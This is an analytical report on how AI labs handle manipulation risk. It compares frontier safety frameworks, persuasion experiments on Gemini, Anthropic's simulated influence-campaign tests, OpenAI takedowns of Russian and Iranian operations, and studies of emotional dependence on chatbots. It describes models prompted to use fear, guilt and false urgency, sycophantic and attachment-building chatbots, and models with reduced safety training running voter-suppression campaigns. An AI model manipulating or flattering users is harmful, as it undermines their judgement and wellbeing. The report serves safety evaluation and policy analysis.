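Google recommends the same security level for manipulation as for its weapons and cyber thresholds, so it isn't singling out manipulation for weaker protection. Only its thresholds for automated AI research call for a higher level. Google's reasoning about speed resembles OpenAI's requirement that severe harm be instantaneous or irremediable. But OpenAI counts slowness as a reason not to track a risk, while Google tracks the risk and lets slowness limit the security it recommends. Google's approach seems better suited to a danger that nobody can yet measure well, because the company still has to look for it.

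Google does not give enough support for its point about social defences. The threshold describes private conversations, which fact-checkers cannot respond to as they can to a false story that thousands of people have seen.

#### What Google's threshold leaves out

Google places manipulation under misuse, which it defines as "threat actors" using a model's capabilities to cause harm. This definition would cover a criminal who used Gemini to run thousands of romance scams, but presumably not a company that tuned its own chatbot to keep lonely people talking, although the two might use similar techniques. The threshold also does not apply to emotional dependence that nobody intended, however many users it affects.

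Manipulation also has no Tracked Capability Level, the lower tier that Google added in April 2026. For now, a model could be manipulative enough to swing a mayoral election or defraud a few thousand people of their savings without reaching any level in the framework.

### OpenAI's governance framework: a risk without tiers

OpenAI added manipulation back to its published policies in May 2026, in its Frontier Governance Framework. The framework lists it as one of four systemic risks, along with cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. "Systemic risk" is the EU's legal term for large-scale dangers from the most capable models.

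OpenAI defines harmful manipulation as risks from "the strategic distortion of human behavior". Unlike Google's definition, this could include a model that manipulates people on its own initiative. But all of OpenAI's examples involve people running a campaign, such as influence operations (covert efforts to sway public opinion) and election interference.

The framework then sets out three tiers of capability for each of the other risks. At Tier 2 for cyberattacks, for instance, a model gives small organisations a substantial boost by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. The section on harmful manipulation is a single paragraph with no tiers. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and says that "this risk tier" may change substantially with further research, although it has not described a tier for manipulation. Google's framework has almost identical wording, but uses it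 to qualify a threshold it has set.

The missing tiers matter because OpenAI uses tiers to decide whether a model is safe enough to release. For the other three risks, it estimates the severity and probability of harm, and it reviews the tiers for each category before accepting the risk that remains after safeguards. It has no tiers for manipulation, and it describes its method of assessing that risk as still in the early stages. The framework's general rule against deploying a model whose remaining risk exceeds an acceptable level still covers manipulation. But because nobody has described that level, it is hard to see how anyone, including OpenAI's own staff, could show that a model had exceeded it.

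The newness of the subject does not fully explain the gap. OpenAI also calls its loss-of-control tiers exploratory, except those on AI self-improvement, but it still wrote three of them. For manipulation, it already had a draft to work from, the 2023 persuasion scale.

OpenAI's other explanation is that monitoring after release suits many manipulation risks better than testing beforehand. Whether it does depends on what the manipulators are doing, and OpenAI's own investigations provide some evidence of that.

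### What OpenAI uses in place of a threshold

OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in 2025. It said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it would instead handle persuasion through the Model Spec, limits on the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

OpenAI's Model Spec bans using the company's products to manipulate political views. But a model often cannot distinguish manipulation from ordinary work, because a student and a covert operative who both want a persuasive essay against rent control may type exactly the same request. OpenAI's limits on campaigning work best against organisations that operate openly and have something to lose, such as a party or a lobbying firm. Covert groups will ignore the limits, so OpenAI has to find these groups by investigating how people use its products, and then close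 their accounts.

OpenAI published its most informative investigation so far, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, on 8 October 2026. It had banned accounts belonging to two campaigns, one Russian and one Iranian. OpenAI rates the impact of such campaigns from 1 to 6, and few score above 2. Johnson (2026) reported in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* that the Russian campaign scored 5 and the Iranian one 4, and that they were the first OpenAI had considered high-impact.

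The Russian group worked in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation. It appears to have controlled a supposed think tank called the Social Research Center, whose leader, "Mia Clark", did not exist. The think tank hired local people, who seem to have done honest research without knowing whom they worked for. The operators also used ChatGPT to produce fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. During protests in Bolivia in May, as Johnson describes, they released a recording of a supposed state water company employee warning that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz, and the government had to deny it.

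The Iranian group invented seven journalists and pitched their articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran to real publications. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that about a dozen outlets, one with almost 2 million Facebook followers, published or republished nearly 100 of the articles. The group also used ChatGPT to write batches of social media comments, which hardly anyone liked or answered.

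#### Would a threshold have helped?

A persuasion threshold would probably not have helped in these two cases, because the operations succeeded by getting into places that people already trusted and did not depend on unusually persuasive text. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reported that the Russian accounts mostly used ChatGPT to write reports for their superiors. OpenAI found that campaigns aimed at established news outlets seemed to reach more people than those relying on fake social media accounts. Antoniuk quotes OpenAI as saying that the operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with AI making some of the work easier.

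A test of how well a model changes people's minds would not have detected this kind of risk, since almost any competent model can tidy up an article or draft a memo. Google's threshold, read literally, would not have applied either, because the campaigns' targets were not talking to the model. The evidence therefore supports OpenAI's position that the way to find influence operations is to look for them after release.

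But monitoring has drawbacks that a threshold does not. It starts only after the model is available, and sometimes stops a campaign only after the campaign has already worked. The earliest of the Iranian articles that OpenAI identified dates from July 2025, fifteen months before the report. OpenAI already blocked access from Russia, but the Russian group got around the block with VPNs, which disguise a user's location, so it may well open new accounts to replace the banned ones. OpenAI can also close accounts only on its own services, and these campaigns used other AI tools as well. Takedowns are nonetheless frequent. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) describes another Russian operation, in which ChatGPT accounts promoted a self-described "expert community" based in Israel.

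The October cases also provide little evidence about the danger described in OpenAI's old High and Critical levels, a model so persuasive that the conversation itself did the damage. A covert group with such a model would not need a fake think tank, and an investigator looking for forged documents or networks of fake accounts might find nothing suspicious. Labs would want to know about that ability before release, and they could test for it as well as monitor for influence operations, since the two address different risks.

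OpenAI's impact scale could partly serve as a threshold. The company publishes the scores, but it has not said in either of its frameworks what it must do when a campaign reaches 5. It could promise, for example, to have outsiders review its detection methods each time.

### The other labs

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has no manipulation threshold. Manipulation is covered in the Frontier Compliance Framework, which Anthropic published in December 2025 to meet California's AI safety law and other legal requirements. On its Transparency Hub, a set of pages about its safety practices, Anthropic says the framework has a tiered system for evaluating models against the risks it covers, including harmful manipulation. Its summary does not explain what a model would have to do to reach a manipulation tier, or what would happen if it did.

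OpenAI has divided its policies in the same way. Both companies leave manipulation out of the framework that sets out their own view of the worst dangers, but include it in the one they wrote for regulators. Harmful manipulation is also one of the four risk areas that xAI took from the EU's code of practice. These companies seem to have put manipulation back on their lists more because of the law than because of any new judgement about the danger. The law may also have influenced Google, which added its threshold about two months after the EU published the code.

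Meta's framework covers only one kind of manipulation, large-scale scams. The frameworks Microsoft and Amazon published in February 2025 had thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks and highly autonomous AI or automated AI research, but not for manipulation.

| Lab | Threshold for manipulation? | How the lab treats it |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Yes, since September 2025 | An exploratory Critical Capability Level, for misuse only, with no lower tier |
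| OpenAI | Not since April 2025 | Listed as a systemic risk without tiers; handled through the Model Spec, limits on political use and takedowns |
| Anthropic | Not in the Responsible Scaling Policy | Assessed under the Frontier Compliance Framework, which Anthropic describes as tiered |
| xAI | Named as a risk area, which does not by itself set a threshold | Follows the EU code's list of risks in the June 2026 framework |
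| Meta | For one kind only | Large-scale scams that depend on winning a victim's trust |
| Microsoft | None in the February 2025 version | Thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks and advanced autonomy |
| Amazon | None in the February 2025 version | Thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research |

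## Can a model's power to persuade be measured before release?

Before releasing its models, Google tests whether they can manipulate people. OpenAI argues that monitoring after release suits many manipulation risks better, although it once rated models such as GPT-4o and o1 for persuasiveness before launch. Google's experiments show that a lab can measure a model's short-term influence on volunteers. They don't establish how much influence would make a model dangerous, and they leave out the covert campaigns that most concern OpenAI.

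### Efficacy and propensity

A test of manipulation can measure efficacy or propensity. Efficacy is whether people change their beliefs or behaviour after talking to the model. Propensity is how often the model tries to manipulate people, for example by frightening them or making them feel guilty, whether or not it succeeds.

A model's propensity to manipulate is easier to measure than its efficacy. Researchers count manipulative tactics in transcripts, and another AI can play the user. Measuring efficacy requires human participants, because a simulated user's change of mind is weak evidence that a person would be persuaded.

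Google's manipulation threshold, a Critical Capability Level (CCL), covers only misuse, so Google judges whether a model has reached it mainly by how well the model can manipulate people (efficacy). How often a model tries to manipulate people (propensity) matters more for manipulation that nobody asked for.

### Google DeepMind's experiments

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, March 2026) reports the fullest test a lab has published. Its nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro covered public policy, finance and health, and involved 10,101 paid participants (3,749 in the United States, 3,590 in the United Kingdom and 2,762 in India).

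Participants first gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers then put about a third of them in each of three conditions:

- In the baseline condition, people read cards that favoured one side and did not talk to an AI.
- In the second condition, people talked to a model that had a hidden goal of persuading them. Its instructions did not mention manipulative tactics, and told it not to deceive people or invent facts.
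- In the third condition, the model had a hidden goal and instructions to use specific manipulative tactics.

Most chatbots have no hidden goal, so the second condition does not represent everyday chatbot use. Conversations lasted at least five exchanges. Afterwards, participants gave their view again and had two chances to act on it, one involving money.

In the policy studies, people considered a national issue, such as reforming farm subsidies in India. They could then sign a petition or donate part of a bonus ($3 in the US) to a campaign group. In the finance studies, they divided an imaginary $1,000 between a safe fund and a risky one, and could ask to see a financial adviser or stake a $1 bonus on their choice. In the health studies, they chose between two food supplements, one more effective and the other less likely to cause side effects. They could then consult a health adviser or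 give up part of their bonus for a trial pack. The researchers told participants at the end that the campaign groups, funds and supplements were fictional.

| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief grew stronger | Both AI conditions beat the cards | Both beat the cards, and the model told to manipulate did best | The model not told to manipulate did worse than the cards |
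| Changed sides | Both AI conditions beat the cards | Both AI conditions beat the cards | The model told to manipulate beat the other two conditions |
| Took a step without paying | Both AI conditions beat the cards | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Committed money | No significant difference | Both AI conditions beat the cards | No significant difference |

These results include persuasion by any means. Someone who changed sides because the model made a good argument counts the same as someone who changed sides because it frightened them, which is why the researchers call their measure "persuasive efficacy".

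The weak results on health are less reassuring than they look. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), Google DeepMind's summary of the research, reported that the AI was least effective on this subject. But Akbulut and colleagues found that the health cards it was compared with were unusually persuasive, perhaps because they took the form of reviews from a focus group. Gemini's built-in caution about health may also have made its conversation dull, since participants found it more repetitive and less knowledgeable on health than on the other subjects. Someone who removed that caution might get a different result.

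Results also varied by country. Participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, while most comparisons between the UK and the US showed no significant difference. On policy and health, Indian participants were more likely to act or commit money even though fewer of them strengthened their beliefs. A lab that tested only in the UK would have missed these differences, and one that measured only beliefs would have missed the differences in behaviour.

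#### More manipulation did not bring more success

To measure propensity, the researchers used a second AI to search the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to fear, false promises and false urgency. It found at least one of them in 30.3% of replies from the model told to manipulate and 8.8% of replies from the model not told to. If tactics occurred independently from one reply to the next, the chance of meeting at least one in five replies would be

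1 − (1 − 0.303)⁵ ≈ 84% for the model told to manipulate

1 − (1 − 0.088)⁵ ≈ 37% for the model not told to

In practice, tactics probably cluster in certain conversations, which would lower both figures. The gap between the two versions is still large, but on policy they did not differ significantly in how often they changed people's minds or got them to act.

Some tactics may backfire. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in the direction the model was pushing, while disparaging other groups and making people doubt their environment were associated with more. These are correlations, so the model may, for instance, have turned to fear when it was already failing to persuade. The researchers also did not correct for the number of comparisons they made.

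A lab therefore can't replace a trial on people with a simple count of the manipulative tactics a model uses. The count is still useful, because a lab can reduce attempts to bypass people's reasoning without knowing which ones work, and Akbulut and colleagues regard such attempts as harmful even when they fail.

### Where Gemini stands against Google's threshold

Google had already used a smaller version of this method to decide whether to release Gemini 3 Pro. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a study of 610 people recruited through an online platform. In the results for British participants, 421 were in the group where a model was told to persuade them and given a set of manipulative tactics it could use, and 189 were in the card-reading group. Google concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the manipulation CCL. The model influenced people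 more than the cards did on most measures, but not significantly more than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. It used manipulative tactics more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, so propensity again rose without a clear rise in efficacy.

Google expresses efficacy as an odds ratio. Suppose that 20 of every 100 people who read the cards changed sides, compared with 30 of every 100 who talked to the model. These numbers are invented, but the calculation is the one Google uses:

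odds ratio = (30 ÷ 70) / (20 ÷ 80) ≈ 1.7

An odds ratio of 1 would mean that the model did no better than the cards. Google also sets an "alert threshold" for each Critical Capability Level (CCL), meant to warn that a model may reach the CCL before the next assessment. Google DeepMind reported that the manipulation results "did not near alert thresholds", but it didn't publish figures for those thresholds, so readers can't tell whether an odds ratio of 2 would have reached the threshold or whether it would have taken 10.

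Google gave more information about cyberattacks than about manipulation. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard cyberattack challenges, which put it over the alert threshold, but it solved none of 13 more realistic ones from start to finish. Google took this as confirmation that the model was still below the critical capability level (CCL). Outsiders can dispute that reasoning because Google showed the steps. For manipulation, Google didn't explain the main step, which is how it got from an odds ratio to a conclusion about "additional expected harm at severe scale".

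The comparison with Gemini 2.5 Pro is also weaker than it sounds, because it could have missed an increase large enough to matter. If 30% of people changed sides after talking to the older model, then even with 421 people per model, the increase would have had to be at least about nine percentage points for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. An increase of two points would mean 200,000 more people changing sides across ten million conversations. Several generations of models could each become slightly more persuasive without any single comparison revealing it, so Google would do better to also compare each new model with one from a few years earlier.

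External testers took a different approach, giving Gemini about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and harm to democracy, and found few overtly harmful responses. This is useful evidence about what Gemini will write for a malicious user, but the testing didn't measure how its writing affects readers.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, has a section of about 15 pages on manipulation, up from about three for Gemini 3 Pro. The section assesses the model against the critical capability level (CCL) for manipulation and includes independent external testing. The report's chapter on safeguards against misuse has sections on cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction but none on manipulation.

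### Testing a model's part in elections and influence campaigns

Other labs also test for manipulation before release. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) lists manipulation among the dangerous capabilities the company assesses, along with cyberattacks and weapons.

Anthropic publishes different tests, which examine whether Claude will help someone deceive voters and how well it could run a campaign. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, reports how the model responded to 300 election-related requests that broke Anthropic's rules and 300 harmless ones. Without the instructions that Anthropic adds in its own app, Opus 5 refused every harmful request and 0.17% of the harmless ones.

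Anthropic then introduced a harder test in which a simulated user starts with a fairly innocent request and gradually asks for more over several turns, working towards, for example, code to clone an elected official's voice or a fabricated election claim packaged to go viral. Anthropic ran each of the twelve scenarios ten times. Opus 5 responded appropriately in 91% of the 120 conversations, or all but about eleven. The drop from a perfect score suggests that single-request tests miss failures that gradual pressure brings out.

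The new test can't yet distinguish one model from the next. Claude Opus 4.8, the previous version, scored 90%, and each model's score has a margin of error of four points. With the app's instructions added, Opus 4.8 scored slightly higher than Opus 5, at 93% to 91%. Anthropic reported that Opus 5 produced fewer failed and borderline responses than Opus 4.8, but the overall scores are too close to confirm this.

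In another test, a model has to run an influence campaign by itself for several simulated weeks. It must find phone numbers and email addresses to open accounts, post in character, read the replies and carry on when the platform bans an account. In one scenario, the campaign tries to discourage a candidate's supporters from voting, and in the other it tries to inflame divisions within a country. Anthropic tested versions of its models with reduced safety training, to measure ability instead of willingness.

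| Model, with reduced safety training | Voter suppression (out of 32) | Polarisation (out of 32) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 23.5 | 26.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 24.0 | 23.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 21.0 | 24.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18.5 | 22.0 |

These are median scores over eight attempts at the hardest level. Anthropic judged that Opus 5 would still need substantial human direction for many steps of a real campaign, and placed it "well below" the ability to run one autonomously. That may be right, but 26 out of 32 is 81% of the points, and Anthropic did not say what score would change its judgement. The fully trained models refused both tasks.

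No real people read the posts in this simulation, so the score measures how well a model manages a campaign, not whether the campaign would persuade anyone. The ability to manage a campaign is still worth measuring, because the Russian and Iranian operations that OpenAI exposed in October relied more on organisation than on eloquence.

### What independent experiments add

Outside academics have mainly studied how well models persuade people, mostly in politics. Akbulut and colleagues summarise the main results. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) found in large-scale experiments that models persuaded people mainly by supplying a lot of factual information. Model size and tailoring arguments to the listener mattered less. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin et al., 2025) similarly found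 that AI agents in the US, Canada and Poland won voters over with relevant facts and evidence. Hackenburg et al. and Schoenegger et al. (2026) also found that models can be more persuasive than people, including political consultants and people with a financial incentive to persuade.

If models persuade mostly through facts, that would help explain why extra appeals to fear and guilt did so little to make Gemini more persuasive. Propensity tests can also miss this kind of persuasion, because a model could be very persuasive by reciting only the true facts that favour one side, without using any of the eight tactics that Google's researchers counted.

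A model that is more persuasive than consultants is past the Medium level on OpenAI's abandoned persuasion scale, but persuading people in single conversations is still far from the nationwide influence that the High level required.

Independent researchers have also studied propensity, meaning how often models try to persuade. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, from the research group FAR.AI, returned to a test of this on dangerous or fringe subjects. In August 2025, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Opus and two Gemini models tried to persuade almost every time when the topic was merely controversial or a conspiracy theory, and less often when it was unambiguously harmful. In the later round, GPT and Claude models had improved while Gemini had become worse. A shared test like this lets readers compare companies, which they can rarely do from the labs' own reports because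 each lab uses different tests.

### What a short study with paid volunteers can miss

All of Google's measurements of people come from single sessions. Someone who talks to a chatbot every day for six months might be swayed a little further each time, or might learn to discount its opinions, and a study of one conversation can't distinguish between these possibilities. It also can't show whether a change lasts. For good ethical reasons, Google's researchers told participants straight afterwards that the funds and supplements were invented, so any later survey would also have measured the effect of that explanation.

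The stakes were deliberately low because researchers can't ethically push people into ruinous investments to see whether a model can do it. Instead, they test whether the model can sway decisions about a small bonus and infer its influence when more is at stake. People may be easier to sway about a supplement they have never heard of than about their religion or their vote. But King suggests that users might be more susceptible when discussing deeply held personal beliefs, and reports that Google is looking for an ethical way to test this.

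Paid volunteers are also a poor guide to how victims of a targeted campaign would react. The volunteers had to complete at least five exchanges, whereas a real target can close the window. But a real manipulator can choose whom to approach, and would look for people who are lonely, frightened or already half convinced. If 1% of the population were highly susceptible, a campaign might contact only them, while a group of 421 volunteers would include about four, too few to noticeably change the average result.

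Evidence conflicts on how much a manipulator gains by tailoring messages to each target. Matz and colleagues (2024) found that messages written to fit a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive, while Hackenburg's team found only small effects. Akbulut and colleagues think the two groups may have meant different things by personalisation. Their own experiments did not cover voice and video, companionship and romance, influence that spreads through a group of friends, or highly personalised techniques aimed at vulnerable people.

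### Testing before release or monitoring afterwards

The October cases already favour monitoring for influence operations. Google's experiments don't challenge that, because Akbulut and colleagues did not examine people using a model to write material for others to read. Anthropic's simulated campaign shows that a lab can test some of this use before release, but no simulation could have predicted the Russian operators' fake think tank.

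For persuasion within a conversation, though, experiments work better than monitoring. A company that monitors its chatbot can read what the model wrote, but it usually doesn't know what the user believed beforehand, what the user did next, or what would have happened without the chatbot. An experiment provides all three, at least for one session. Persuasion may also be hard to spot in a transcript, because a model that changes minds with selected facts looks much like a model answering questions.

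OpenAI already relies on imperfect tests for other risks. Before deployment it measures "proxies" for dangerous abilities, and it accepts that some of these tests can help show that a model hasn't reached a threshold but can't prove that it has. A persuasion trial could serve the same purpose. If volunteers changed their views no more after talking to a new model than after reading a few cards, the lab would have reason to worry less about single conversations, though not about months of them. A trial with 610 people is also very cheap for a company that trains frontier models.

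Google has a test, but outsiders can't yet verify any action its result would trigger. Publishing the alert threshold as a number would partly fix this. King announced that Google was releasing all the materials needed to run the same studies, so OpenAI could run them on its own models before the next launch.

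## How common is emotional dependence on chatbots, and does use cause it?

Emotional dependence takes weeks or months to develop, so researchers can't measure it in a single session, as they can with persuasion. OpenAI's only published estimate, from October 2025, is that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or about 1.2 million people at the time, show signs of heightened attachment to it. Experiments have found that a warm chatbot makes people somewhat more attached than a cold one, but nobody has yet shown how often ordinary use causes serious dependence.

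### OpenAI's estimate

The figure comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which also covered two kinds of mental-health emergency. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, according to Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*, so even a tiny percentage is a lot of people.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People, out of 800 million | Share of messages |
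|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05%, including suicidal thoughts |
| Heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

Some people appear in more than one row, so the rows can't be added together. The attachment row covers people who may be attached to ChatGPT at the expense of their relationships, well-being or obligations. OpenAI inferred attachment from conversations, which is much weaker evidence than a clinical assessment. Its method would probably miss someone who has stopped seeing friends but only asks ChatGPT for recipes.

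A weekly figure also doesn't show how many people are affected over a year. If the same 1.2 million people were attached every week, the yearly total would be 1.2 million. If each person's attachment lasted four weeks and never came back, the total would be 13 times as high, at 15.6 million.

OpenAI does not appear to have published a newer estimate. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) put ChatGPT's weekly users above 900 million but gave no new rates. At 1.2 billion users, the same 0.15% would be 1.8 million people, but the rate may well have changed, since OpenAI has replaced its models several times. The company also warned in 2025 that later measurements might not be comparable.

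A newer but broader figure comes from a leaked OpenAI document. *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals* (Faisal, 2026) relays a New York Times report that about 15% of ChatGPT conversations seek life advice, nearly half of them about relationships and other interpersonal problems. Asking how to apologise to a sister is not dependence, so this figure is weak evidence of how many users are dependent.

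### Why rare cases are hard to count

Suppose a detector catches 90% of dependent users and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else. If 0.15% of users are truly dependent, then among a million users there would be:

1,500 dependent users × 90% = 1,350 correct flags

998,500 other users × 0.1% ≈ 999 false flags

999 ÷ (1,350 + 999) ≈ 43% of flags are false

The detector makes few mistakes about ordinary users, but ordinary users outnumber dependent ones by more than 600 to 1. A simple count of flags would put the rate at 0.235% instead of 0.15%. A lab that knows its detector's error rates can correct for this:

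true rate = (share flagged − false-flag rate) ÷ (share of true cases caught − false-flag rate)

= (0.235% − 0.1%) ÷ (90% − 0.1%) ≈ 0.15%

The correction is very sensitive to the false-flag rate. If the detector wrongly flagged 0.2% of ordinary users but the lab believed the rate was 0.1%, the corrected estimate would be 0.26%, or about 2.1 million out of 800 million people instead of 1.2 million. Measuring such a small error rate requires checking many users. At a rate of 0.1%, reviewers checking 10,000 ordinary users would find about ten false flags, so few that the real rate could easily be half or nearly double what they found.

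OpenAI acknowledged the problem in a footnote, saying it has to tolerate some false positives to find a useful share of the real cases. It didn't give its detector's error rates or say whether it had corrected the 0.15% for them, so outsiders can't tell whether the estimate is more likely to be too high or too low.

### What Anthropic found in Claude conversations

Anthropic has counted conversations instead of people. In *How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship* (2025), it classed 2.9% of about 4.5 million randomly sampled conversations as "affective". These are conversations in which people turn to Claude for emotional or psychological reasons, including interpersonal advice, coaching, counselling, companionship and romantic roleplay. Companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5% of the sample.

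University of Michigan's *People are asking AI models for life advice. Is that prudent?* describes a later Anthropic analysis of a million conversations. People sought personal advice in about 6% of them, and 12% of those were about relationships, or 0.7% of all conversations. The equivalent share in OpenAI's leaked document is around 7%, about ten times as high. The companies may define the category differently, but people probably also use Claude more for work, so low rates on Claude are not good evidence of low rates on ChatGPT.

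*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a later study by Anthropic researchers and outside academics, used Claude models to classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. The researchers looked for three problems that might weaken users' own judgement: Claude distorting users' beliefs, users handing over moral judgements, and users handing over personal decisions. In one pattern, people asked Claude for the exact wording of romantic messages and when to send them, over 50 to 100 or more exchanges.

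Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. But around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of at least one of the three problems, compared with less than 1% for software development. An average across all of Claude's uses therefore understates the risk to people who bring it their personal problems.

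These rates describe the potential for harm. Sharma and colleagues also searched for signs of actual harm, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message that Claude had written. They found signs that users had adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and had taken distorted actions in 0.018%. Both are probably underestimates, because people who regret taking a chatbot's advice often don't return to tell it.

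The severe rates are less certain than they look. The classifier came within one level of a human's rating in more than 95% of checks, but the scale had only four levels: none, mild, moderate and severe. A classifier could therefore pass this check while mistaking moderate cases for severe ones, which could greatly inflate a rate as low as 0.076%.

Users rated the riskier conversations more favorably than average, so training a model on their ratings could make the problem worse. Moderate and severe risks also became more common in user feedback between late 2024 and late 2025, though the mix of people sending feedback may have changed.

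Anthropic's rates can't be compared directly with OpenAI's estimate, because the rate depends on what is counted. In the same data, OpenAI found signs of attachment in 0.15% of users but only 0.03% of messages.

### The first large trial

OpenAI had never studied its users' emotional attachment before it began working with the MIT Media Lab in late 2024, according to The New York Times' *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*. The two groups published an analysis of ChatGPT conversations and a randomised trial in March 2025.

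*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) used automated classifiers to search more than 3 million conversations for cues such as loneliness, pet names and requests for emotional support. The study concentrated on people who talked to ChatGPT aloud, and surveyed 4,076 of them. Among roughly 6,000 of the heaviest users, most showed any given cue rarely or never. The cues appeared regularly in the top tenth, and a few people showed them in more than half of their conversations.

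Phang and colleagues also followed heavy users for up to three months. Most showed emotional cues at a steady or falling rate, but a small group showed them increasingly often. The data couldn't show whether ChatGPT or something else, such as a divorce, had caused the increase.

The trial was meant to give better evidence about causes. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person a mode (text, neutral voice or more expressive voice) and a type of topic (personal, impersonal or open-ended). Of the 2,539 people recruited, 981 finished, or about 109 in each of the nine groups.

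Participants who spent more time with ChatGPT ended the month lonelier and more dependent on it, and socialised less. But the researchers had randomised the type of chatbot and the topic, not the time people spent. They adjusted for initial loneliness, but someone whose relationship ended in the second week might have both become lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more. Participants also averaged only 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes, so the trial is a poor guide to the effects of talking to a chatbot for hours.

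On average, participants became slightly less lonely over the month and socialised slightly less. Fang and colleagues had no comparison group without a chatbot, so they couldn't rule out other explanations, such as holidays or the time of year.

Voice users were less lonely and less dependent than text users who spent the same amount of time with ChatGPT. However, the expressive voice also led people to use ChatGPT for longer (6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for text), and longer use was associated with worse outcomes. Comparing people at equal lengths of use leaves out the voice's effect on how long they use it, so it doesn't show whether a more expressive chatbot would leave someone better or worse off overall.

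*Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) examined the same 981 people and found that they initially preferred emotional support from humans, but their preferences moved towards AI during the month. The paper attributes this shift to routine conversation with ChatGPT. That is plausible, but there was no comparison group without a chatbot, which weakens this conclusion too.

### Experiments with warm and flattering chatbots

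Later trials varied the chatbot's personality. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues altered the internal workings of Llama 3.1, an openly available model, to create five versions ranging from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to these versions for short conversations every weekday for four weeks.

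People who talked to the warmer versions felt sadder when conversations ended, by about 6 points on a 100-point scale, and became more interested in having an AI companion in the future, also by about 6 points. At first, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth session the difference had fallen to 4 points.

Wanting something more while liking it less is a pattern that psychologists associate with addiction. Kirk and colleagues found signs of it in 23% of participants, and estimated how many people would have to use a warm chatbot instead of a cold one to produce one extra case:

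number of people = 1 ÷ difference in the rate of cases

The answer was 23 people, which implies a difference of about 4 percentage points. The number fell to 11 when a warm chatbot that also discussed emotional subjects was compared with a cold chatbot that discussed politics. This is the best evidence so far that a lab's design choices can cause attachment. The researchers classified small changes in questionnaire answers over a month, not disrupted lives, so the result does not mean that 23% of chatbot users are addicted.

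Attachment peaked at moderate warmth, and the researchers estimated that the typical model released in 2025 was fairly close to that level. Participants also liked the colder versions more over time. A lab might therefore be able to reduce attachment and lose fewer users than early reactions would suggest.

Flattery from a chatbot can affect how people feel about their friends. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 Americans to a chatbot that agreed with them, a neutral one, one that challenged them, or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed personal problems with it every other day for three weeks. By the end, people with the agreeable chatbot were nearly as inclined to seek advice from it as from friends and family. They rated their satisfaction with their social lives at 5.51 out of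 7, compared with 5.70 for people with the neutral chatbot.

The trial found a small change in how participants felt about their relationships but none in how much time they spent with other people. In a separate experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 500 people tried all three chatbots, and 54.6% chose to continue with the agreeable one. A lab that makes its model less flattering may therefore lose some users to a rival.

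### What happens when people stop

Most of these results compare one chatbot with another. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of chatbot use itself in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*. They paid 625 Americans who regularly used ChatGPT to give up AI assistants, randomly assigned them to stop for either two weeks or one day, and used a browser extension to block AI websites.

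The people who stopped for two weeks saw more people in person than the others did. They also became less lonely than the others by 0.10 standard deviations, which is like moving from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 46th. Two weeks after the experiment, the difference in loneliness was still 0.16 standard deviations.

Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, so emotional attachment probably doesn't explain much of the effect. Some began asking relatives and colleagues the questions they would have put to ChatGPT. This suggests a chatbot could make people slightly lonelier without anyone becoming dependent on it, and a detector that looks for emotional language would miss this effect.

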